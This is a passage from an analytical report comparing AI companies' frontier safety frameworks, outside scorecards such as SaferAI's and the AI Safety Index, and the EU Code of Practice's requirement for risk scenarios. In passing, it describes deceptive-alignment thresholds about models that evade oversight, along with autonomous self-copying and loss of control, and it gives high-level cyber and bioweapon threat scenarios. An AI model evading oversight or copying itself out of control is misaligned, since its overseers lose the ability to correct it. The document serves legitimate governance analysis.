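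Meta also explains which harms it left out. An outcome must be catastrophic, and Meta must be able to simulate a plausible path to it. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently achieve it at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same skills. Its effects must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria make the framework easier to apply, but they favour harms that are easy to test. The Center for AI Policy objected that Meta covered only misuse and ignored how AI agents could cause a catastrophe themselves. One of Meta's outcomes, long-running scams in which criminals gain a victim's trust before taking their money, fits the criteria poorly. Such scams already exist, so only the lower cost would be new, and the damage builds up over time.

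Meta's framework is arguably the best example of the Seoul commitments adding detail. It explains how the company chose its thresholds and gives specific examples of intolerable situations, as clause II of the commitments recommends. Some of its details are unusually precise, such as a cyber scenario involving software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Meta may have more detail in private, since it withheld the full steps of its scenarios while it worked out how to balance transparency and security. It did not set fixed pass marks for its tests because it considered the science of evaluation too immature.

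### Microsoft, Amazon and the xAI draft

Microsoft defined its risk levels by the skill of the attacker instead of by scenarios. For biological and similar weapons, a model rates Medium if it gives an expert some help with a known threat, High if it gives meaningful help to someone with a scientific education, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill. The company tests its most advanced models on general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. Models that show frontier capabilities get a deeper assessment, which takes account of the resources available to the attackers in Microsoft's threat models. Microsoft did not publish those threat models, and it kept its thresholds qualitative so that they would remain flexible.

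Amazon's thresholds are shorter. A model crosses the biological threshold if it provides expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. The word "reliably" makes this a demanding condition, since a model that helped one non-expert in ten succeed might not meet it. Amazon listed the kinds of tests it would use, including uplift studies, but not the results that would show a model had crossed the threshold.

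The xAI draft had almost the opposite strengths. It named public benchmarks and gave sample limits for its models' scores (xAI, 2025). For example, the limit on a test of practical virology was "X% (e.g. 15%)". This was strict, since expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own fields and the best language model in January 2025 scored 35.4%. But the figures were placeholders, and xAI left the real benchmarks and limits to a future version. The draft also did not explain who would use the model, or how a high score would lead to an attack.

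The table uses the same rules as for the 2023 and 2024 frameworks. Meta's cyber total is higher than the four elements in its corporate network scenario because it also includes definitions from elsewhere in the framework.

| Element | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Biological: small cells and skilled groups; cyber: loose | Low-skilled people to experts | Non-experts; moderately skilled hackers | None |
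| Model capability | Laboratory and scientific help; autonomous hacking | Enables known or novel weapons; enables destructive attacks | Expert-level instruction; finds and exploits vulnerabilities | Loose |
| Route | Biological: loose; cyber: stages of an attack | Biological: none; cyber: loose | None | None |
| Target | Biological: none; cyber: patched corporate networks and popular software | Biological: none; cyber: critical infrastructure and hardened targets | None | Biological: none; cyber: critical infrastructure |
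| Size of harm | Loose | Loose | Loose | Loose |
| Test | Loose | Loose | Loose | Loose |
| Likelihood | None | None | None | None |
| **Biological total (of which loose)** | **5 (3)** | **4 (2)** | **4 (2)** | **3 (3)** |
| **Cyber total (of which loose)** | **6 (3)** | **6 (3)** | **4 (2)** | **4 (3)** |

The average is four elements for biology and five for cyber, compared with four and 4.7 for the three frameworks published before the Seoul summit. With so few frameworks and some close judgements, the difference for cyber is not meaningful. The newcomers' frameworks were about as detailed as those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published without any commitment, and the newcomers were no more willing to estimate likelihood.

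Much of their wording also seems to come from those competitors. Microsoft's four levels have the same names as OpenAI's, and at the Critical level both companies refer to an expert who develops a "highly dangerous novel" threat. Microsoft's High level for cyberattacks includes "novel zero-day exploit chains" (attacks that combine previously unknown flaws) and "complex malware", both of which also appear in Anthropic's policy. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon thanks METR for feedback. By May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum was describing the published biological thresholds as slight variations on a single core threshold. The Seoul text cannot be the source of these similarities, because it does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks by users.

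The smaller publishers' frameworks show how much freedom the commitments left. Magic's has one of the most precise descriptions of an attacker among the frameworks that METR quotes: a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". G42's cyber threshold is a model that automates powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets", a phrase that covers every target. Cohere concentrated on risks to its business customers, including insecure code and illegal discrimination. All three companies had signed the same commitments, so the differences in detail must come mainly from the companies themselves.

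### Second versions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

It is easier to tell whether Seoul added detail at the companies that already had frameworks, because each framework can be compared with its own earlier version. OpenAI did not revise its framework in time for Paris, and METR's March 2025 edition still quotes the beta version from 2023.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on October 15, 2024, followed by versions 2.1 and 2.2 in March and May 2025. Version 2 made the biological threat model much clearer. The earlier policy covered all misuse with one definition, based on a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. Version 2 has separate thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain or make such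 weapons.

In a passage quoted by METR, the policy also explained how Anthropic would judge this help. Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had money, up to a year and no initial specialist expertise. This specifies the attacker and much of the test, but the only threshold it gives is the word "significantly". Because the date is fixed, the baseline doesn't change over time, as it does in Meta's uplift studies.

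The higher threshold, CBRN-4, covers help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic defined it as enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed programme. Version 2 thus filled a gap in version 1.0, which had excluded groups with state-level resources from its misuse threshold.

For cyberattacks, by contrast, Anthropic weakened its commitment while describing the capability more precisely. It gave examples such as developing complex malware and carrying out network intrusions that are hard to detect, but it no longer had a threshold for cyber misuse. It listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed more investigation, because it didn't yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards it would require. It also noted that the same capabilities could help defenders.

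The detailed autonomy tests in version 1.0 are also no longer central in version 2, which instead has thresholds for automated AI research, such as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a forum post comparing the versions, notes that the new policy has little on autonomous replication and nothing on a model copying itself out of the company's control.

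Anthropic attributed the update to "the lessons we've learned over the last year". This is credible, because version 1.0 already contained a plan to develop precise threat models, starting with biology. The Seoul commitments may have encouraged the company to publish more of that work, but they do not explain why it gave up a cyber threshold five months after promising to set thresholds for severe risks.

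Google DeepMind published version 2.0 six days before the Paris summit. The company widened its biological category to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but dropped the separate threshold for experts who develop novel biological threats, which left one threshold instead of two. A model reaches it by significantly assisting "a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) and so substantially increasing their ability to cause a mass casualty event. The capability is clearer than before, and "mass casualty event" is somewhat more precise than "severe harm". The threat model still specifies four elements, two of them loosely.

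The cyber thresholds gained more detail. A model now meets one of them if it reduces the overall cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024. Google DeepMind doesn't explain how it would measure the cost of an attack, so this counts as a loose test. It brings the cyber total from five elements to six, three of them loose. The likely attacker also changed, from an amateur in the first version to a "fairly well-resourced" group in the second. The company suggested that such attacks could become significantly more frequent, but did not estimate by how much.

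Other parts became less informative. The rationale beside each threshold explained why the capability was dangerous in version 1.0, but in version 2.0 it mainly justified the level of security recommended for the model's weights. Clause II calls for an explanation of how a company chose its thresholds, so a revision written to satisfy it would more likely have expanded the original rationales. Google DeepMind also aimed in version 1.0 to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but in version 2.0 it said only that it intended to test them "regularly".

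Google DeepMind had planned its biggest additions before the Seoul summit. Version 1.0 of its framework listed chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, along with AI systems that act against humans, as candidates for inclusion. Version 2.0 includes all of these. The new section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, has two thresholds based on whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight. Google DeepMind removed its separate category for autonomy and explained in a footnote that the new section covered most of the same risk.

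Version 2.0 lists the same four influences as version 1.0 and adds a brief by the Frontier Model Forum. The acknowledgements thank METR, the UK AI Safety Institute and several other research organisations, but there is no mention of Seoul. The summit deadline may well have determined the week of publication, as the previous summit probably did for version 1.0, but the new threat models seem to have come more from the company's own plans, carried out with help from outside researchers.

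## Outside scorecards and comparisons of frameworks

The Seoul commitments named nobody to judge whether companies had kept their promises, so outside researchers began doing it. Some give each company a percentage or a letter grade, while others only describe what the frameworks have in common. Stelling and colleagues expect ratings to work through reputation, which matters to companies when they hire staff and deal with regulators. But ratings can make threat models more specific only if specificity improves the score. In the main scorecards it adds very little, and there is little evidence that a score has led any developer to write a specific threat model.

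### The Bletchley scores and an early rubric

The first scorecard, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, appeared in 2023, before the Seoul summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues wrote it for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. They compared the six companies' replies to the Bletchley request with the 42 items on the British government's list of good practices. A company got two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for the rest. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two people checked every score. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

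Responsible capability scaling, which includes setting risk thresholds in advance, was the part of the list closest to threat models. Anthropic did particularly well there, as the only company with a published policy. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly in this category, and Microsoft had only referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. Having thresholds at all was enough to stand out at this stage, since Anthropic did well even though its misuse threshold did not make clear what a model would have to be able to do to reach it.

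The reviewers called the UK government's list "best practice", although the government had said that best practices for frontier AI "have not yet been established". All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, and the reviewers suspected that its wording was too broad or vague.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a more general method in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. The rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them more concrete, and graders mark each criterion from A to F. Only four companies had published frameworks by then, and the paper did not grade any of them. Stelling and colleagues later objected that criteria such as "robustness" name an important property but don't specify which practices would satisfy it. Two graders could agree that a framework should be robust and still disagree about whether it needs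 a threat model.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI based its first ratings, published in 2024, on any public document it could find, including research papers. For the later study, Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks. Some companies publish far more than others, and a research paper may describe something a company did once and does not plan to repeat.

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company gets one of seven marks per criterion, from 0% to 100%, and firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked every mark for consistency. SaferAI published a reason for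 each of the 780 marks, with quotations from the frameworks.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

Risk modelling, the study's broader term for building threat models, makes up 40% of the score for identifying risks, or 10% of the total score. Other criteria reward single elements of a threat model. A company can earn up to 7% of the total by stating how much harm it would accept and with what probability, nearly 5% by defining clear thresholds and watching for changes in outside risk, and about 3% by showing that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the risk within its limit. Together with risk modelling, these criteria account for about a quarter of the total.

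None of the 65 criteria gives credit simply for naming an attacker or a target. Microsoft's framework includes elements of a threat model, distinguishing attackers by skill and mentioning critical infrastructure as a target, but it scored only 5% for risk modelling because that score is based on published scenarios and a method for building them.

### Meta's framework under SaferAI's rubric

Meta scored highest for risk modelling, at 41%. The table shows how Stelling and colleagues arrived at that figure. Red teaming means trying to make a model fail or do harm.

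| Criterion | Weight within risk modelling | Meta's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes risk models for every domain it covers | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Defines its method for building them | 28% | 50% | 14 |
| Updates them with findings from red teaming | 6% | 0% | 0 |
| Gives priority to the most severe and probable scenarios | 6% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Has independent experts validate them | 20% | 25% | 5 |
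| **Total** | **100%** | | **40.5** |

Meta published at least one scenario for each of its catastrophic outcomes, which earned it half marks on the first criterion. For full marks, it also needed to publish the scenarios it decided not to prioritise, list the experts it consulted and justify its claim to have looked for every route to the harm. On method, Meta got credit for working backwards from outcomes to causes. The rubric's ideal is a formal technique with each branch broken into measurable steps. One example is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into the events that could cause it. Meta lost most of the marks for priority because it published no estimates of probability or severity.

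Risk modelling contributed about four percentage points to Meta's overall score of 21%. Without them, Meta would have scored 17%, close to the median. A perfect score for risk modelling would have raised its total to 27%, still behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

Publishing risk models is not the easiest way for a company to raise its score. Magic, for example, scored 10% both for publishing risk models and for using external auditors. Publishing scenarios as good as Meta's would raise its overall score by 1.6 points. Promising annual external audits, as G42 does, would raise it by two points and take only a sentence to write, though the audits themselves would cost money.

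G42 came third overall but scored 15% for risk modelling, much lower than its governance score. Its framework lacked a detailed threat model even though SaferAI, a rater, had contributed to it.

Companies can also learn more from each other about governance than about threat models. A framework that combined the best governance practices in the twelve frameworks would score 75% for governance, far above the median of 20%. One that combined the best risk modelling practices would score only 49% for risk modelling, and Meta's framework is already close to that.

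### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. Its AI Safety Index has had four editions. In the first, released on December 11, 2024, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got D+ and xAI got D-, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. The summer 2025 edition covered seven companies (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025), and the winter edition, released on December 2, 2025, covered eight (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). The latest edition came out in July 2026 and covers nine (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026).

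For the 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades in each domain and then averaged the domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

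Safety frameworks are one of the six domains, so they make up a sixth of the overall grade. One of the domain's four indicators, risk identification, covers threat modelling along with literature reviews and red teaming. If a reviewer weighted the four indicators equally, risk identification would make up about 4% of the overall grade, and threat modelling only part of that.

The institute takes these four indicators from SaferAI and uses evidence that SaferAI supplied, but its own reviewers do the grading. Some people have also contributed to more than one assessment. Zach Stein-Perlman was an author of the 2023 review and runs AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard that the institute uses in another domain. Jonas Schuett commented on the 2023 review before co-writing the 2024 rubric. Agreement among scorecards may therefore be partly due to shared people, criteria or evidence.

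The table compares the two ratings for the five companies in the index that have frameworks. SaferAI's figures are from the study by Stelling and colleagues. The letter grades are from the institute's 2026 edition, which covers later versions of some frameworks. SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk modelling | Index grade for safety frameworks |
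|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 18% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 13% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 41% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 31% | D |

Meta and xAI score highest for risk modelling but have the lowest grades for their frameworks. The institute's reviewers called Meta's threat modelling "strong", apart from weak coverage of chemical and biological risks, and found some of xAI's useful. But they marked Meta down because it did not disclose its thresholds and its board had no power over releases. They marked xAI down because nobody at the company had defined authority to act on its framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework, received D-, only one step below xAI.

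These priorities give developers little reason to add threat actors or routes to harm to their frameworks. They may still be sensible, because a precise threat model is not much use at a company where nobody has the authority to stop a release.

### Comparisons that give no grades

METR's *Common Elements* compares frameworks without scoring them. The first edition, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and the editions of March and December 2025 covered twelve. METR quotes the passages in which companies describe the practices they share, and says that including a document in its index of frameworks is not an endorsement. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), and the Frontier Model Forum also compared frameworks without scoring them.

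With such comparisons, readers can easily see that one company describes an attacker's budget while another writes only of "significant" help. Companies writing new frameworks can also borrow wording from them. This may have made frameworks more alike without making them more specific, since a company that copies a competitor's threshold also copies its omissions. METR is not a detached observer, because it proposed the idea of these frameworks and advised some of the companies that wrote them.

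### Did the scores lead to better threat models?

Low scores in 2023 do not seem to have pushed companies to publish thresholds sooner. Meta and Amazon, which had the two lowest scores, did not publish frameworks until February 2025, after promising them at Seoul, and Microsoft waited just as long. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within seven months of the scoring, but both were already working on them when the reviewers scored them.

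SaferAI's scores show no improvement either. Longterm Wiki reproduces part of a press report on what appears to be an earlier round, in which Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. None of the five scored higher in the study by Stelling and colleagues. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and the tabulated effects were all reductions in scores, none of them for risk modelling. Google DeepMind lost marks for less precise thresholds and for no longer naming the councils that oversee its decisions.

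Grades in the Future of Life Institute's index have risen. In the first edition, all the safety frameworks got D+ or lower, according to the University of York. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all scored above D+. But Meta had no framework in December 2024, so it could improve just by publishing one, which it had already promised to do at Seoul. The institute has also changed some of its reviewers and indicators. And because each domain gets a single grade, a retreat elsewhere can mask progress on threat models, or the reverse. In 2026, the reviewers praised several companies' threat modelling but criticised them for weakening their promises to pause development.

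The reviewers of the winter 2025 edition complained that companies lacked "transparent threat modeling" and measurable thresholds. Seven months later, the institute listed more detailed threat modelling as one of Meta's strengths. This may not have been a response to the complaint, because the framework Meta published in February 2025 already ranked first for risk modelling in SaferAI's ratings. The institute also described the fuller frameworks of 2026 as appearing while legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

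Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI variously credit the Seoul commitments, other organisations' policies and new laws as influences on their frameworks, but none of them credits a score. This also suggests that the influence came from sources other than ratings.

Companies take some notice of the raters. Five answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the winter 2025 edition, which Cumming described as a first, and five answered in 2026. But 16 of the questions in the 2026 survey concern whistleblowing, while only nine cover safety practices, frameworks and teams. The index may well have made companies more open about how employees can report problems, but it seems less likely to have made them more open about how a model could help someone attack a power grid.

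### xAI's missed deadline

xAI's threat model did become more specific after outside criticism. The company missed its own May deadline for revising its February 2025 draft framework, and the Midas Project and others criticised it that month. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and test results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyber capabilities in xAI's own draft. xAI published the final framework in August.

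The final version, from August, explains much better how a disaster could happen. The draft described no route to an attack, but the final version identifies "critical steps in major risk scenarios", including five in the design of a chemical or biological weapon. Stelling and colleagues consider this the best published example in the industry. xAI also defined the scale of harm that concerned it as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. These changes account for most of the framework's high score for risk modelling.

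xAI weakened other parts of the framework. It removed the draft's specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 had partly exceeded the month before, and replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Outside experts, who were due to test xAI's safeguards under the draft, might now only receive unredacted documents. The August framework explains more than the draft did about how an attack might unfold, but less about which test result would make xAI act.

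xAI's changes do not match the criticism very well. The Midas Project had complained that the framework was late and that the draft did not explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards. xAI dealt with the lateness, but on safeguards its final framework scored 5% for risk treatment, the lowest of the twelve, and 0% for its description of security measures. Its threat models improved, though they had not been the main complaint.

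The timing also has other explanations. xAI had promised the revision before anyone criticised the delay, and the EU had published its Code of Practice in July. Criticism may well have hastened the final version by making the delay embarrassing, but it probably did not produce the five steps. Further ratings had little visible effect on the company. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the 2026 index and did not answer the survey.

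### Objections to the ratings

Raters judge companies' written frameworks, which may not match what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues accept this and point to xAI, which had committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. They argue that a framework exists partly so that outsiders can hold a company to it, so a low score is informative even if the company does better in private. The Future of Life Institute calls it "a significant limitation" that it has to assume companies' reports are truthful. Wang, Huang and colleagues came closer to judging conduct by scoring 16 companies on how far their publicly disclosed behaviour matched the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. The average was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. But this method also depends on what companies choose to disclose.

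Companies' threat models are often more detailed than what they publish. Anthropic and Meta both said they withheld details of their scenarios, so a low score may reflect caution about helping attackers. SaferAI's rubric allows companies to redact dangerous information, but a rater can't give credit for a scenario that nobody outside the company has seen.

A company can also meet a criterion poorly. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework contains a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. A company could describe an attack in seven precise steps, get the most important one wrong and still score well. Detecting such errors would require experts in biology or hacking, and probably access to the company's test results.

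Another complaint is that the standards are unrealistic. Commenting on the 2024 grades, the University of York notes that frameworks concentrate on testing models after development instead of designing them to be safe, so high scores were never likely. Stelling and colleagues call their own standard aspirational and agree that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They respond that a company could score 54% using only commitments its peers have already made. This is a good answer for audits and risk committees, but a weaker one for threat models, where the best existing practices would earn less than half marks.

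Company rankings also differ between scorecards. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, but AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that AI Lab Watch also counts safety research and other work outside the frameworks, and they regard the ratings as complementary. That view is reasonable, but the differences mean that a company can usually find a scorecard on which it does fairly well.

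The scores within each scorecard also depend on judgement. If another rater had given Meta 75% instead of 50% for publishing risk models, Meta's risk modelling score would have risen by ten points, but its overall score by only one. SaferAI publishes its reasons so that readers can dispute particular marks, and the 2023 reviewers shared a spreadsheet in which readers can change the scores. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which makes its results harder to check.

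Finally, developers can write their frameworks to earn high ratings. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may encourage strong promises made mainly for reputation. On 16 of their 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that lead in model capabilities, and they suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier because they face less pressure to carry them out. Scoring vague language lower gives some protection, because outsiders can later check a firm promise. A threat model is harder to fake than most of what the raters reward, because experts can judge whether the steps in a published scenario make sense as soon as it appears, whereas a promise of annual audits takes a year to test.

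## The EU Code of Practice and its requirement for risk scenarios

A low score can embarrass a company but carries no penalty, whereas violating the European Union's AI Act can lead to one. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act requires developers to write risk scenarios, which describe how a model could lead to large-scale harm. However, the Code largely lets developers decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, and developers submit most of the results to a regulator in confidence. They could therefore make their private threat models much more specific without changing the published ones.

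### The duty in the AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

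Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. They must also tell the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Article 55 doesn't explain how to assess a risk, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code that would. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The code's safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

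The drafters assumed that only five to fifteen companies would have to follow the chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company that doesn't sign still has to demonstrate compliance with its legal obligations by other means.

### From a listed risk to a decision

The final text sets out a process with four main steps. One of the drafters reproduces the text on an unofficial website (Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*).

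Signatories must first identify systemic risks. They must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This is a large change from the Seoul commitments, which named no harms. Anthropic dropped its threshold for cyber misuse in October 2024 without breaking any rule, but a signatory of the Code can't leave cyberattacks out of its assessment.

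For each risk, signatories must then develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail". This requirement is one sentence long, and nothing in it requires a scenario to include an attacker, a target or a sequence of steps. The glossary adds little, defining a risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise".

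The word "appropriate" does set some requirement, because the glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. A regulator could reject a scenario too vague to assess. But the glossary also lets companies meet the standard through best practices, meaning those that providers of such models accept among themselves, so a company can more easily defend a scenario with little detail if all the providers write similar ones.

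In the third step, **analysis**, Signatories gather background information, such as data on past incidents, and test the model. They then do risk modelling, which the glossary defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk could materialise. The drafters note that people often call this threat modelling. The standard is higher than for scenarios, since the modelling methods must be "at least state-of-the-art". Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but the estimate can be a number, a range or a single word such as "moderate".

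Finally, signatories decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must justify these tiers and add a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, they cannot proceed until they have reduced it and repeated the assessment.

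### A cyber scenario in practice

The earlier example of a gang holding a hospital-payments company to ransom illustrates the four steps. Identification is automatic because cyber offence is on the list.

In the scenario, the developer describes the gang's skill and resources, the stages of the attack and the victim. If it wrote only that "criminals use the model to attack critical infrastructure", that might pass as a scenario, but an engineer couldn't work out from it which network to simulate.

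During analysis, the developer studies past ransom attacks and then tests the model in a simulated payments network. Under an appendix to the chapter, the testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. They may need to give the model hacking tools, for example, or remove its tendency to refuse. Suppose the model completes the whole attack in 3 of 50 attempts (6%).

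The developer uses a risk model to connect that result to the harm. The developer may find that the gang used to fail at moving from machine to machine, that the AI model removes this bottleneck, and that more gangs would now try. With the figures used earlier, expected damage rises from $200 million a year to $1.2 billion. The Code would also allow the developer to rate the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high", which would not show the sixfold increase.

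Suppose the developer's next tier starts at a success rate of 10%. The model's 6% is below this, but with only 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. A developer that allows for this by treating 5% as the limit would have to add safeguards or restrict the release, then assess the model again, while one with a smaller margin could go ahead. Both could claim to have followed the Code, because it requires an "appropriate" margin without specifying a size.

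The table compares the chapter's requirements with the seven elements of a threat model.

| Element | What the chapter requires | How little might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Testing that matches the abilities of the attackers in the scenario | Any attacker the developer chooses |
| Model capability | Measurable tiers | Tiers at levels the developer chooses |
| Route | Modelling of pathways to the harm | A few general steps |
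| Target | Nothing specific | No target |
| Size of harm | An estimate of severity | A word such as "high" |
| Test | State-of-the-art evaluations | Tests the developer selects |
| Likelihood | An estimate of probability | A word such as "unlikely" |

The chapter therefore requires six of the seven elements in some form, including likelihood, which none of the frameworks in the earlier tables estimated. Although its sentence on scenarios is open-ended, the chapter requires more complete threat models than any other pressure discussed so far.

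The Code describes those who might steal a model in more detail than those who might misuse one. Signatories must protect their models against theft by at least a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. The descriptions of the listed risks refer to people who misuse a model only as "malicious actors".

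The Code also gives developers a reason to keep scenarios vague. It exempts a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one from some requirements, including independent external testing. To qualify, the developer must not foresee any "materially different" risk scenario for the new model. This is easier to argue when the old scenario is broad. A model that can attack power grids as well as payment companies clearly goes beyond the hospital scenario, but it fits within "criminals attack critical infrastructure". The exemption also depends on benchmark scores, which limits how far a developer could exploit this.

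METR has written a template for a framework that complies with the Code, with sample scenarios and tiers. Its sample cyber tier concerns a model that can carry out attacks autonomously. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this language and that developers can change it. The November 2025 version of the template marks which parts derive from the Code and which rest on METR's interpretation. If companies adopt the samples, their frameworks will look more specific partly because METR filled in what the Code's drafters left open.

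### Drafting and signatures

The drafting took nine months and included several rounds of comments from companies, civil society groups and independent experts. Developers commented in separate workshops as well as through a general survey. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had sixteen commitments on systemic risk, while the final version has ten.

Developers objected to the Code's burden and to requirements they thought went beyond the Act. Civil society groups objected that the third draft treated risks to fundamental rights as optional. The final text is a compromise on this point. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they search for systemic risks, but these are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. A company that concludes they don't qualify as systemic therefore need not write a scenario for them.

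The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote that it had involved "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They recommended that the Commission review it regularly, for example every two years. A later edition could set a minimum level of detail for scenarios once regulators have seen what companies submit.

The first list of signatories had 26 names, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. A later list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Newswav reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. Alibaba and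 DeepSeek are not on the list either.

Companies had practical reasons to sign the Code. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, which is more predictable than a dispute over the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

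Seven of the twelve companies with published frameworks signed the Code's safety and security chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia did not. The non-signatories form a rough comparison group, but Meta complicates the comparison. It had the highest score for risk modelling in SaferAI's ratings, and it published its scenarios five months before the Code was final, so the Code can't explain them. Meta still faces European pressure, however, because it has to comply with the Act.

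xAI is a better candidate for an effect, because it added critical steps to its risk scenarios less than six weeks after the Commission published the Code. The Code requires signatories to specify pathways to harm, so it fits this change better than the public criticism of xAI does. But xAI also removed its specific capability thresholds, while the Code requires measurable tiers. If xAI was writing for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, it followed one requirement in public and moved away from another. It may also simply have finished the revision that it had promised in February.

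Mistral AI is a different case because it had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. Under the Code, it must write one if any of its models pose systemic risk and show it to the AI Office, but the public may still see only a summary.

### What the AI Office receives

Signatories produce two main documents. The first, a framework, describes the company's general process, its risk tiers and the safeguards that each tier requires. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier the company has reached so far. The Code does not list risk scenarios among the framework's contents.

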